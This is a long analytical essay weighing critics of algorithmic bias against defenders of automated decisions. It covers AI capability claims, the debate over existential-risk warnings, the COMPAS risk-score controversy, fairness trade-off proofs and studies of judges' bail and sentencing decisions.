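
Broussard distinguishes general AI from narrow AI. General AI is "the Hollywood version", which might run a robot butler, become sentient or take over the government. Narrow AI is mathematics applied to a particular task, such as recommending songs. She writes in the introduction to *Artificial Unintelligence* that computer scientists gave up on general AI in the 1990s, and that narrow AI "is what we have".

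In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859 and probably the most famous open problem in mathematics. Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that Alpöge had found the proof with Claude, the company's language model. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and Lean's community certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. Claude has also been used for large programming tasks. In July 2026 Jarred Sumner described in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* how it translated a program of about 535,000 lines into another programming language in 11 days, with one engineer supervising.

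A system that can do both of these things, and also translate letters and summarise books, is not narrow in Broussard's sense. But her definition of general AI also requires sentience and a wish for power, and the proof doesn't show whether Claude is sentient. She was right that a machine can be useful without having a mind, but wrong to treat broad ability as just as imaginary as sentience.

Her later comments on language models have a similar weakness. In October 2024 she gave Google's NotebookLM the text of *Artificial Unintelligence* and asked it to summarise each chapter. The book describes kindergarten children who count the pockets in their classroom and often get the number wrong. The summary turned this into children collecting "pocket money". Broussard attributes this to the model picking likely words, since "pocket money" is a far more common phrase than "pocket data". The summary's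 footnotes also led to unrelated passages. She concludes that such models "produce mediocrity, not excellence".

She found real mistakes, and her explanation of the first is reasonable. But she tested one product on one day in 2024 and drew a conclusion about a whole kind of technology. A proof that mathematicians had failed to find for more than 160 years is not mediocre. Models may do best where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and much of programming. No such check exists for a summary of a book or a decision about whether a teacher is any good.

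Broussard has not changed her main theme. She told Keen On America, an interview programme, that AI was dramatically disrupting the world but still compounding inequality. In the podcast episode *More Than A Glitch* (April 2026), she discussed technochauvinism, choosing the right tool for the task and Hollywood's influence on how people imagine AI.

Much of that theme never depended on the machines being weak. The insurance example assumes that the model is accurate. Philadelphia's inventory would have been just as empty with better software, because nobody had time to count the books. A better formula would still have given Castaneda a grade for an exam she never sat, and she would still have needed somebody to hear her appeal. Broussard's preference for the right tool also still applies, though it now leads to different choices. A city that followed it might choose driverless taxis over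 human drivers, and might still decide that buses were a better use of the money.

Broussard's arguments that did depend on the limited abilities of machines now look doubtful. She writes in the Titanic chapter that there are "some things machines will never learn" and that human judgement is always necessary. As a forecast, this is hard to defend after 2026. A better argument for keeping people involved is that a person who loses a job or a university place should be able to put her case to someone with the power to change the decision. This would hold even if the machine made fewer mistakes than the official.

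### Do warnings about advanced AI distract from present harms?

In her thesis, Broussard says she usually goes out of her way to explain that AI is "not an existential threat, merely another technology". An existential threat is one that could wipe out humanity, for instance if AI systems escaped human control. Many writers on algorithmic bias go further and argue that warnings about such a threat draw attention away from people AI is already harming, and that this suits the companies that build it.

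Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who runs the Distributed AI Research Institute, is one of the best known. Democracy Now!'s *Deep Unlearning* (2026) recounts that Google fired her in 2020 over a paper about the costs of large language models and their tendency to promote racism. Duran (2026) opened a November interview with her, *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)*, by asking whether the "apocalyptic storyline" about superintelligence was a marketing scheme to seize natural resources and consolidate power. Gebru described cult-like behaviour among technology executives and the damage data centres do to the environment.

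Mollenkamp and Amistoso (2026), in *AI May Threaten Humanity One Day*, drew the same contrast in September. They wrote that data centres were already an environmental threat to many Black and Brown communities while leaders debated a future threat to humanity. Noble seems less inclined to choose between the two. Harriot (2026), in *Is A.I. Going to Murder Us?*, asked whether AI was a bigger threat than capitalism, white supremacy or authoritarianism, and introduced Noble's answer with the words "we might not have to choose".

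The linguist Emily Bender (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence* that "AI" has never referred to a coherent set of technologies and was a marketing term from its first use, in a 1950s grant proposal. People now apply it to systems that predict protein shapes, play chess or match photographs of faces. Lumping these together, she says, suggests that one piece of technology can do everything. Her warning is useful to anyone who hears that "AI" is dangerous or fair. It is weaker against people who worry about advanced AI, because they usually have particular systems in mind, and a single language model now does many jobs that once needed separate programs.

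The suspicion about motives is reasonable, since a company may gain if people think its product is powerful enough to end the world, but a warning that benefits a company can still be true. Broussard had a stronger reason for dismissing the danger in 2018, when she thought general AI existed only in films. That reason is now much weaker, so anyone who still rejects the warnings needs a different one.

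*Big bang, low bar*, a 2024 reply to a *Nature* editorial that told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday", argues that the worse a possible failure would be, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. In one survey of machine-learning researchers, the median respondent gave a 5 per cent chance that human-level AI would lead to an outcome such as human extinction. An engineer who gave a bridge a 5 per cent chance of collapse would act before cracks appeared. Critics can reply that engineers have seen many bridges fall, while the 5 per cent is a guess about something that has never happened.

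Some people worry about both kinds of harm and refuse to choose between them. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, an essay on the discussion site LessWrong, argues that people who worry about one danger usually worry about others too. The disagreement is partly over a psychological question, which Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested.

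*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments run between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a danger to humanity. Others read five about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or five about AI's benefits, and a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that writing style would not differ between groups. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of outcome. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely the outcomes were in the next ten years and how serious they would be.

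The alarming headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. Ratings of immediate harms also rose by 0.18 points in the first experiment, whereas they should have fallen if the headlines had distracted people from those harms. In every group of the third experiment, participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

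One result points the other way. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. But the researchers had registered 69 hypotheses across the three studies, and with that many tests, three or four would pass the usual 5 per cent threshold by luck even if the headlines had no effect. After a correction for this, the result fell just short of the threshold, and it did not reappear in the larger third experiment. Overall, the evidence is against distraction, at least among people who have just read headlines.

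That is narrower than what the critics fear. Participants could rate both dangers highly, but a newspaper's front page and a parliament's timetable have limited room, so attention to one danger can leave less for the other. To test the critics' claim about institutions, a researcher would need to count such things as committee hearings, research grants and investigations of biased systems before and after warnings about extinction became common in 2023.

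Other evidence suggests that talk of extinction is not a very effective distraction. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigns about existential risk have not mobilised the public for long, partly because people avoid thinking about death and find it hard to imagine exponential growth. Public concern rises more when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. In September 2026, while leaders debated the threat AI might one day pose to humanity, Mollenkamp and Amistoso reported a poll in which about 53 per cent of Americans said they were extremely or very concerned about AI's environmental impact.

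## The opposing case: models can be fairer than people and easier to correct

Broussard wants people to choose the right tool for each task, which requires knowing how well people perform the task without a computer. O'Neil's three tests for a harmful model don't compare the model with people, but defenders of automated decision systems start with that comparison. A biased model may still be an improvement if the loan officer or judge it replaces is worse. The economist Sendhil Mullainathan, quoted in Communications of the ACM's *Keeping Algorithms Fair*, thinks every report of a biased algorithm should make people worry even more about how humans make decisions now.

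Much of the evidence comes from American courts. *Fragile Algorithms and Fallible Decision-Makers* (Ludwig and Mullainathan, 2021) describes a study in which judges in Essex County, New Jersey, predicted in 1977 and 1978 how likely 960 defendants were to offend again. Twenty years later, the predictions had a correlation of about 0.2 with what the defendants had done, so they accounted for only about 4 per cent of the variation. Judges also differ from one another, and in New York City the most lenient fifth released defendants before trial at a rate nearly 25 percentage points higher than the strictest fifth. Louisiana judges gave sentences about 6 per cent longer after the state university's football team lost a game it was expected to win, and the effect was larger among judges who had studied at that university.

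Rearrest rates among defendants whom judges only just decided to release also suggest racial bias. If judges held everyone to the same standard, Black and white defendants in this group should have the same rate. Ludwig and Mullainathan cite a study that found a lower rate among the Black defendants, which suggests that judges accepted more risk from white ones. If police arrest Black people more readily for the same behaviour, the true difference in reoffending was even larger.

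This evidence lowers the standard a model has to beat, but it doesn't show that any particular model beats it. Ludwig and Mullainathan acknowledge that some of the algorithms courts adopted were no more accurate than the judges.

### Testing a manager and testing a model

In *Biased Algorithms Are Easier to Fix Than Biased People*, Mullainathan (2019) compares two studies he helped to run: the experiment with job applicants' names and the study of the health-risk algorithm. For the first, he and the economist Marianne Bertrand collected job advertisements every day, faxed invented résumés to employers, set up phone numbers with voicemail and waited months for replies. They learned that employers discriminated on average, but not whether any particular firm had. The health study required no deception. His team could look at the software's scores patient by patient and map the racial differences,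 work he calls "technical and rote".

He also thinks biased algorithms are easier to fix than biased people. Training people to overcome unconscious bias seems to have a modest effect at best. But his team and the software's manufacturer both built prototypes that corrected the health algorithm. The team then offered hospitals and other health systems free help building an unbiased version, and many accepted.

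Mullainathan ends with a memory from soon after his family moved from India to Los Angeles, when he was a child. They had their picture taken at Sears, and their faces barely showed because the equipment was set up for white skin. He writes that it is much easier to fix such a camera than a photographer who fails to see dark-skinned people. That is true, but even an easy repair can take decades, as it did with Kodak's colour film.

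Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination In The Age Of Algorithms*, extend the argument to proving discrimination. They point out that a court trying a discrimination case needs to know what rule an employer used and why, but employers may lie about this, and some don't know. An investigator can change one fact and run a model again, which nobody can do with a loan officer's decision. With the invented lender's formula, for example, changing only the applicant's district would reveal the ten extra points for living in the east.

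The investigator doesn't need to understand the code. Kleinberg and colleagues accept that people often have to run a program, not just read it, to find out what it will do. But they distinguish the program that scores applicants from the program that uses past data to build it. This second program needs an explicit target, a list of inputs and a set of past cases, and an investigator can examine each. If women get lower scores, the cause might be a target that puts them at a disadvantage, an input that tracks sex, or something outside the model, such as unequal schooling.

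Their most surprising suggestion is to let some models use race. Suppose teachers mark Black pupils' recommendations one point too low on a ten-point scale. A Black pupil with a 6 will do as well at college as a white pupil with a 7. A model without data on race must treat every 6 alike, so it underrates the Black pupil. Given that data, the model could learn from past students' college grades to add the missing point. American law often discourages using race this way, although doing so would reduce the effect of the teachers' bias.

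In *The Equality Machine*, the law professor Orly Lobel extends the case to dating, health and other subjects, arguing that technology is often better than people at detecting discrimination. When critics call an algorithm a black box, she asks, "what about the black box of the human mind?", a line quoted in a symposium on her book in Notice & Comment, the blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*. In the same symposium, the legal scholar Mark Lemley suspects that people object to biased AI partly because they can see its bias, while a judge who gives men longer sentences than women never mentions sex.

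Lobel's site for the book presents a choice between criticising automation and steering it to do better. The health study suggests this is a false choice, because the manufacturer changed its target only after outsiders criticised the old one. Inside Story's reviewer was respectful but also found "a strong thread of techno-optimism" in the book.

### The New York bail simulation

Within a day or two of an arrest, an American judge usually decides whether the defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) used records of New York City arrests from 2008 to 2013 to test whether a model could make this decision better. They trained it on defendants' current charges, criminal records and ages, but not their race. The model predicted failure to return to court because that was the only risk New York law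 told judges to consider. The paper uses "crime" as a general word for the outcome it predicts, but its main results for New York are about missed court dates.

The records showed whether released defendants came back to court, but not what jailed defendants would have done. Lenders have the same problem with applicants they refused, and it can make a model look better than it is. Suppose a judge jails a man with a short criminal record because he says in court that he plans to leave the state. The model's data include the short record but not what he said. If the researchers assumed that he would behave like released men with similar records, they would count his release as a success for the model.

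The researchers' solution was to compare lenient judges with strict ones. Largely by chance, each judge got a similar mix of cases. If a lenient judge and a strict one each see 100 defendants, the lenient judge might release 90, of whom 18 miss court, and the strict judge 80, of whom 14 miss court. The model then chooses ten of the lenient judge's 90 to jail instead. Because the judge released those ten, the records show whether they missed court, so the researchers don't have to guess. If seven did, jailing all ten would have left 80 people free and 11 missed dates, three fewer than under the strict judge.

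In New York, the model did better than the stricter judges in comparisons like this one. But the method can test only decisions to jail more people. To estimate what would happen if the model decided every case, the team had to assume how the people judges had jailed would have behaved if released. They first assumed that these people would have behaved like released defendants with similar records, and then tried less favourable assumptions.

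In the full simulation, the model could either cut missed court dates by up to 24.7 per cent with no change in the number of people jailed, or cut the number jailed by up to 41.9 per cent with no increase in missed dates. These gains were possible because judges had released many high-risk defendants while jailing low-risk ones.

Judges may have had other goals, such as preventing violence. A model that predicts missed court dates could release dangerous people who reliably appear in court. But the researchers found that every category of crime fell in the simulation, including violent crime.

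Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues also found that the city could make these gains while reducing racial disparities. They expected Black and Hispanic people to benefit most from less jailing, because these groups made up nine in ten of those in jail. If that share stayed the same, about 38 of every 42 people spared jail would be Black or Hispanic. A very large number of Black and Hispanic defendants would then avoid jail, even though each group's chance of jail would fall by the same proportion, leaving the relative disparity unchanged. A city that wanted to narrow that disparity would have to make it a separate aim.

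This is strong evidence that the judges were making avoidable mistakes, but weaker evidence of what a court would gain by buying a model, because the model decides alone in the simulation. Albright notes in a study of bail in Kentucky that such comparisons don't show what happens when a person sees the score and then decides.

### Why a bias that is easy to fix may survive

Mullainathan's "rote" test required a hospital to hand over its patients' scores, medical records and bills. Most critics can't get similar data. Houston's teachers never got enough access to check their own scores. When Manish Raghavan, a computer scientist at Cornell, led a study of 19 companies selling hiring software, the researchers had to rely on what the companies had made public. Raghavan told Fortune (2019) that vendors say their customers become more diverse, but that recommending more people doesn't guarantee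 recommending the right ones.

Defenders of algorithms accept that the benefits depend on regulation. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues want a legal duty to store a model's data and open them to examination, and they warn that without such safeguards discrimination could become harder to detect than it is now. Mullainathan says that algorithms can reduce discrimination "with proper regulation", but that the United States doesn't have it, and he calls for a well-funded agency with trained auditors. His article is therefore more cautious than its headline. He shows only that a biased algorithm is easier to fix for someone who has the data and the authority to change it.

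Owners may also decline to fix problems that others find, as Houston's school district did when it refused to correct individual scores. Ludwig and Mullainathan concede that many algorithms in criminal justice have disappointed and that some have done harm. They blame "shoddy construction" and regulations that give builders and buyers little reason to do better. This diagnosis is sensible, but it makes their optimism hard to test, because every failure can be blamed on the builders rather than the idea. A city choosing between a judge and a model needs to know how the models it can buy tend to perform.

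People and models also differ in scale. O'Neil describes a student with bipolar disorder who was rejected by several supermarkets because they all used the same personality test. Suppose five managers, deciding independently, each have a 50 per cent chance of rejecting a good applicant. The chance that all five reject him is 1 in 32, or about 3 per cent. If all five rely on one test with the same error rate, it is 50 per cent. Each manager is wrong as often as the test, but an applicant who meets five managers has five separate chances of a fair decision.

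Scale also helps with corrections, though critics mention this less often. Mullainathan estimates that the health algorithm affected about a hundred million people. Nobody could retrain hiring managers on that scale, but changing what the algorithm predicts could help patients in every hospital that used it.

Alex Miller compared algorithms with people in a 2018 *Harvard Business Review* article, *Want Less-Biased Decisions? Use Algorithms*, and complained that critics seldom ask how well a system would work without its algorithm. One reply is that many institutions buy software to save money, and hearing appeals would use up the savings. In Arkansas, a program that allocated home care cut 20 hours a week from the help given to Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, and she could not get an explanation. A lawsuit eventually revealed errors affecting people with cerebral palsy or diabetes. As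 Mullainathan would predict, the fault could be identified once someone was able to examine the program, but a nurse, even a biased one, could at least have listened to Dobbs.

Miller's question also leaves out combining models with human judgment. A hospital could use a model to search its records for neglected patients and have nurses review the list, which might work better than either alone. So the existing human decision is the right standard for judging whether a model is an improvement, but it shouldn't be the only alternative considered.

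### How technologists received the books

People who work with numbers had mixed reactions to the four authors. An association of mathematicians awarded O'Neil the Euler Book Prize, and even her critics at Mathematica accepted part of her warning.

O'Neil annoyed a different group in November 2017, when she wrote in The New York Times that academics had largely failed to study how algorithms affect society. Researchers who had spent years doing so objected loudly, and they had a good case. Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum had published *Bias in Computer Systems* in 1996. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues had proposed a mathematical definition of fairness in 2012, and Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst had worked through the legal problems in 2016. O'Neil's claim was more accurate for some departments than others. The philosopher Catherine Stinson still found the subject relatively untouched in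 analytic philosophy when she wrote *Fuck the Algorithm* (2022). The title is a slogan British students shouted at protests over their exam grades.

By the end of 2019, technologists were arguing mainly about what to do with biased systems, rather than whether they existed. Axios' *A tug-of-war over biased AI* (2019) divided the field into "bias-fixers", who included most of the large technology companies, and "bias-blockers", who wanted to keep AI out of some important decisions. The fixers' view was still the dominant one. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern machine learning who led AI research at Facebook, shared Mullainathan's article with the comment "Bias in data can be fixed." This was an odd summary, because the health algorithm's fault lay in what it was built to predict rather than in its data.

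### Is the data biased, or the algorithm?

LeCun's view caused a much bigger argument in June 2020. Someone had given a blurred but recognisable picture of Barack Obama to a program that sharpens photographs, and it had produced a white man with blue eyes. LeCun wrote on Twitter that "ML systems are biased when data is biased". He explained that the program had learned from a collection of mostly white faces, and that the same program would make everyone look African if trained on pictures from Senegal. Timnit Gebru, who then co-led Google's AI ethics team, replied that the harms of machine learning could not be reduced to biased datasets. The exchange grew bitter, and LeCun announced that he was leaving Twitter.

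They were partly using the same words for different things. Stinson notes that "algorithm" can mean a piece of pure mathematics, which it is silly to call racist. It can also mean a whole system in use, such as a police force's face recognition, which can obviously be biased. Stinson asks about something in between, a set of rules for a particular task.

Alphabetical order is her simplest example. In 2020, school boards in the Toronto area used it to assign pupils to online classes and then ran short of teachers. Pupils whose surnames began with Z, most of them Chinese-Canadian, had to wait two more weeks for lessons. The list of names contained no errors, so correcting the data would not have helped. The same rule does no harm when it decides which exam hall people sit in, so calling the algorithm "biased" here means that the rule is unfair for a certain use.

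In other cases, the bias comes from what a program is designed to optimise. Stinson cites k-means, a standard method of sorting data into groups, which places a chosen number of centres so that the points are as close to them as possible overall. A simple version could be used to site two clinics along a road where a hundred people live at the start, a hundred live 10 kilometres along, and five live at 20 kilometres. Total travel is shortest with a clinic at each of the two large settlements. The five people at the far end are then the only ones who have to travel, 10 kilometres each. The data are complete and correct, but minimising total travel gives a small group little weight.

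That is not necessarily unfair. Stinson describes an altered k-means that gives the small group a centre of its own. On this road, that would save the five people a total of 50 kilometres but make the other 200 travel a total of 1,000. Many people would prefer the original plan. The example shows that an algorithm can favour a majority without any fault in the data, but not that it is always wrong to do so.

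The British exam grades of 2020 show how bias can enter through the way a model is built, even when the data are reasonable. As with the International Baccalaureate, the pandemic had cancelled the exams. The model adjusted each pupil's grade partly according to the school's past results, which were complete. But if no pupil at a school had ever earned the top grade, the model could not award it to anyone there, however good she was. The adjustments tended to lower grades at state schools in poor areas and raise them at private schools.

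LeCun was probably right that the white faces in the training pictures were the main reason for Obama's transformation, but the rule for choosing a face also matters. Suppose a blurred picture fits a white face and a Black face equally well, and the program always picks the kind it has seen more often. If 60 per cent of its training pictures were of white people, it would produce a white face every time. Stinson reports that some recommendation systems do give results more biased than the data they learned from.

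Gebru's position has therefore held up better as a general claim. The computer scientist Deborah Raji later defended a similar position on Twitter, and Data Smart Schools' *Deb Raji on what ‘algorithmic bias’ is (… and what it is not)* (2021) summarises her argument that better data and more technical rigour can't simply fix the problem. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues are hopeful about algorithms but take the same side on this question. They call the people who build algorithms, and the choices those people make, the technology's "Achilles' heel", which is close to O'Neil's view that models are opinions.

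Pedro Domingos, a retired computer science professor, went further than LeCun and said the algorithms now making decisions were mathematically incapable of bias. A statistician replied in *Retired computer science professor argues that decisions are being made by algorithms* (2020) that Domingos had no good reason to be so confident in the systems that score borrowers or advise parole boards. But the statistician shared some of Domingos's doubts about attempts to remove bias, because a correction adds another human choice to the model and can make the results worse.

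## Are risk scores less fair than the judges who use them?

Criminal courts are a good place to test O'Neil's claims against those of her opponents, because researchers have studied risk scores there in real use. A risk score estimates how likely a defendant is to miss a court date or be arrested again. Many American judges see these scores when they decide whom to release before trial, and some also see them at sentencing.

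O'Neil's main example is the prison questionnaire from her first chapter, the Level of Service Inventory–Revised (LSI-R). She accepts its question about earlier convictions but objects to questions about when a prisoner first had dealings with the police and whether his friends and relatives have criminal records. In New York, she notes, Black and Latino males aged 14 to 24 made up 4.7 per cent of the population but 40.6 per cent of the people police stopped and frisked, and more than nine in ten of those stopped were innocent. A man from a comfortable suburb may have nothing to report except the arrest that put him in prison. If a prosecutor brought up a brother's criminal record in court, the defence would object and a serious judge would agree. O'Neil therefore thinks that for such questions "any weight above zero is unreasonable". Her blog post *Weapon of Math Destruction* (2014), published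 on mathbabe two years before the book, discussed an article by Sonja Starr, who objected that the scores depended on a defendant's characteristics rather than the crime.

Defenders of the scores reply that judges already take such things into account, and do it inconsistently. O'Neil herself cites a finding that federal sentences for Black men are nearly 20 per cent longer than for white men convicted of similar crimes, and she concedes that scores make sentences more consistent and slightly shorter on average. But she asks whether the scores remove prejudice or only hide it. In a 1997 Texas murder case, a psychologist linked the defendant's race to his future dangerousness. Lawyers could read this in the transcript and attack it, which they can't do with a hidden formula. *Automated Justice*, Raher's (2017) review of O'Neil's book, connects this to a defendant's constitutional right to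 challenge the evidence against him.

The defenders overlook that a judge who hears about a terrible childhood may treat it as a reason for mercy, whereas the questionnaire can only add points for it. But O'Neil's objection also depends on how the score is used. Rhode Island used the LSI-R only to choose prisoners for programmes meant to keep them from reoffending, while judges in Idaho and Colorado used it in sentencing. It is much easier to justify using a man's background to offer him help than using it to lengthen his sentence.

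### ProPublica's test of COMPAS

In May 2016, a few months before O'Neil's book came out, the news organisation ProPublica published *Machine Bias*, an investigation of another score, COMPAS, sold by the company Northpointe. The article compared two people arrested for petty theft in Broward County, Florida. COMPAS rated Brisha Borden, a Black teenager, high risk and Vernon Prater, an older white man with a record of armed robbery, low risk. Borden had no new charges when the story appeared, while Prater was serving eight years for breaking into a warehouse and stealing electronics.

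The reporters needed more than two cases to establish a pattern, so they used Florida's open-records law to get the scores of everyone the county had assessed in 2013 and 2014. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how they matched the scores to court records by name and date of birth. They counted a person as a reoffender if that person had a new arrest within two years, leaving out traffic tickets and arrests for missing court. COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10, and they treated any score of 5 or more as a flag.

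| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| No new arrest | 1,795 | 1,488 |
| Of these, flagged | 805 (45%) | 349 (23%) |
| New arrest | 1,901 | 966 |
| Of these, not flagged | 532 (28%) | 461 (48%) |
| All flagged | 2,174 | 854 |
| Of these, new arrest | 1,369 (63%) | 505 (59%) |

The false positive rate was almost twice as high for Black defendants. The opposite mistake, a low score for someone who went on to reoffend, was much more common among white defendants. The next day, O'Neil welcomed the investigation in *propublica report recidivism risk models are racist* (2016), on mathbabe, and called it a direct test of the score's accuracy.

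Northpointe responded by citing the last row of the table, which shows how many flagged defendants went on to reoffend. A judge who sees a flag wants to know how likely the defendant is to reoffend, and the rates were similar, 63 per cent for Black defendants and 59 per cent for white defendants. By this measure, the score slightly favoured Black defendants.

ProPublica also made a mistake. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) points out that the reporters dropped people whose two years were not yet up if they had not reoffended, but kept them if they had. This raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2 to 45.1 per cent. It hardly affected the false positive rates, because those count only people who did not reoffend. The error therefore distorts estimates of how likely a flagged person is to reoffend, but correcting it doesn't refute the charge that COMPAS makes unequal errors.

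The scores also failed Northpointe's own standard, because the same rating meant a lower risk for women than for men. Among people rated high risk, 61.2 per cent of men reoffended within two years but only 47.5 per cent of women. A judge who didn't know this would treat women too harshly. Northpointe sold a separate test for women, but Broward County did not use it.

### Why both sides' figures can be right

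In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, the statistician Chouldechova (2017) showed why the two measures conflict, as they did for the invented lender. Suppose two groups of 1,000 defendants have reoffending rates of 50 and 30 per cent. In both groups, the score flags 60 per cent of the people who will reoffend, and 60 per cent of the people it flags do reoffend. The score is therefore fair by Northpointe's measure.

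| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Will reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Of these, flagged | 300 | 180 |
| All flagged | 500 | 300 |
| Flagged, but won't reoffend | 200 | 120 |
| Won't reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 40% | 17% |

Group A has more false positives because more of its members are flagged, and it has fewer harmless people to divide them by. Chouldechova's general formula is

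false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × t

Here p is the base rate, v is the share of flagged people who reoffend, and t is the share of reoffenders whom the score flags. The false positive rate is 1 × 0.667 × 0.6 = 0.40 for group A and 0.429 × 0.667 × 0.6 = 0.17 for group B. If v and t are the same for both groups but p is not, the false positive rates must differ. In Broward County the recorded base rates were 51 per cent for Black defendants and 39 per cent for white defendants.

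A court could still equalise the false positive rates by lowering group A's to 17 per cent. But if a flag still had to mean a 60 per cent risk, the formula would give t = 0.26 for group A, so the score would miss about three-quarters of that group's reoffenders, compared with 40 per cent of group B's. If victims tend to live near offenders, group A's neighbours would suffer most of the extra crime.

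Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that give a probability instead of a flag. They considered three demands. A score of 30 per cent should mean a 30 per cent risk in both groups, which statisticians call calibration. The average score of people who will reoffend should be the same in both groups, and so should the average score of people who won't. No score can meet all three unless both groups reoffend at the same rate or the score predicts perfectly.

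The reason takes only a little algebra. If a score is calibrated, a group's average score equals its base rate. Call the average score of future reoffenders y and that of everyone else x, and suppose that both are the same in groups A and B. Then

0.5y + 0.5x = 0.5 and 0.3y + 0.7x = 0.3

The only solution is x = 0 and y = 1, which means the score is certain about every defendant and always right. The proof doesn't depend on computers, so a judge who estimated risks in her head would face the same limit. The unequal error rates alone therefore can't show that a court should go back to relying on judges.

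### Do unequal error rates wrong anyone?

The philosopher Brian Hedden argued in 2021 that fairness doesn't require equal error rates across groups. In his example, everyone has a coin marked with its true chance of landing heads, and people are assigned at random to one of two rooms. Someone predicts heads for every coin whose chance is above one half. Suppose room A has 50 coins that land heads 80 per cent of the time and 50 that do so 20 per cent of the time, while room B has 20 of the first kind and 80 of the second. Among the coins that land tails, the predictor will have wrongly predicted heads for 20 per cent in room A but only 6 per cent in room B. Hedden considers these predictions fair because the predictor applied the same rule to everyone and used the best information possible.

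The argument is convincing about coins, and it shows that a gap in false positive rates isn't enough to prove a score unfair. But it doesn't show that COMPAS is fair, because nobody can observe a defendant's risk directly. A calibrated score can also leave out relevant information. If a court gave every defendant the average risk of his district and ignored his record, the scores would be right on average in each district, but a man who had never been in trouble would get the same score as a neighbour with ten convictions.

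Chouldechova takes a more practical view and considers how a court uses the score. Suppose the court gives one year in prison to people with low scores and three years to people flagged as high risk. Among defendants who do not reoffend, Black defendants then get longer sentences than white defendants on average. The gap is the two-year difference in sentence multiplied by the difference in false positive rates. With ProPublica's figures that is 2 × 0.214 years, or about five months. If the flag led to job training instead, the same errors would mean more training for Black defendants who do not reoffend. The extra five months are a real burden on people who did nothing further wrong, whatever one thinks of the coin example. They are also a reason to keep such scores out of sentencing, where mistakes do the most harm.

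ProPublica and Northpointe both counted arrests, which are a poor measure of offending. Suppose that half the people in each of two groups of 1,000 commit another offence, but police arrest 80 per cent of the offenders in one group and 50 per cent in the other. The records will show base rates of 40 and 25 per cent. A score fitted to those records could be perfectly calibrated for arrests and still rate the first group as more dangerous, although both groups reoffended at the same rate. A 2013 study of the LSI family of scores, which ProPublica quotes, found racial differences more consistently in the United States than in Canada, and suggested that bias in the justice system might distort the measurement of "true" reoffending.

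This objection weakens Northpointe's defence more, because that defence depends on a score meaning the same thing for everyone. But it also makes ProPublica's figures uncertain, since some of the "false positives" will be people who reoffended and weren't caught. Nobody can correct either set of figures without knowing how many offences police miss in each group. Counting only violent crimes might help, if police are less free to ignore them, but only 20 per cent of COMPAS's forecasts of violent reoffending came true.

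### What judges did with the scores in Kentucky and Virginia

These arguments concern only the score, but a judge who has seen it usually decides whether a defendant goes free. A 2011 Kentucky law required judges to consult a risk score when setting bail and made release without payment the default for people at low or moderate risk. The law professor Megan Stevenson studied more than a million criminal cases in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018). She found that judges changed how they set bail, but the number of people released before trial rose only slightly, and the change faded as judges returned to their old habits. Missed court dates and pretrial crime also rose slightly. She found no effect on racial disparities in detention after allowing for trends that varied across the state.

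Albright found that racial disparities in bail terms grew among Kentucky's judges under the same law. Much of the increase arose because judges in whiter counties followed the lenient default more often. But individual judges also departed from it more often for Black defendants at moderate risk than for similar white defendants, even though the recommendation was the same for both.

In Virginia, judges saw a score when they sentenced people for certain nonviolent felonies. Stevenson and the economist Jennifer Doleac found that people with high scores got longer sentences than before and people with low scores got shorter ones, as O'Neil would have expected. However, they detected no gain in public safety and no fall in imprisonment. One reason was that judges were lenient with young defendants, who tend to have high scores because these formulas give age a lot of weight. In Broward County,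 ProPublica found that defendants under 25 were 2.5 times as likely as middle-aged ones to get a higher COMPAS score, even after allowing for their records.

Many people would agree with judges who are more lenient towards young defendants. A 19-year-old is more likely to reoffend than a man of 45, but he is often less to blame for what he did. A risk score measures only the likelihood of reoffending. Stevenson and Doleac estimated that judges who followed the recommendations strictly would have sent fewer people to prison but given young defendants longer sentences. A judge who overrides a score may have misjudged the risk or decided that something else matters more, and both count as errors in a study that measures only reoffending.

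### Are the judges' overrides any good?

Bail is a better test, because judges setting bail are legally supposed to consider mainly risk. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023, published in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied a large mid-Atlantic city where judges had long seen an algorithm's recommendation and often ignored it. The economists wanted to know whether the judges who ignored it had information the algorithm lacked.

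The economists compared each judge with the algorithm at the same level of leniency. If the algorithm could have released as many people with less misconduct, the judge's overrides did harm. Like the New York researchers, the economists could not observe what jailed defendants would have done if released, so they also relied on the near-random assignment of cases to judges. They measured how misconduct among low-scoring defendants changed from strict judges to lenient ones, then extended the trend to a hypothetical judge who released all of these defendants.

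Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm. On average their overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 per cent of the usual rate. Nearly 70 per cent of them would have done at least as well by choosing at random whom to override. The results were similar whether the researchers counted missed court dates, new crimes or only violent ones.

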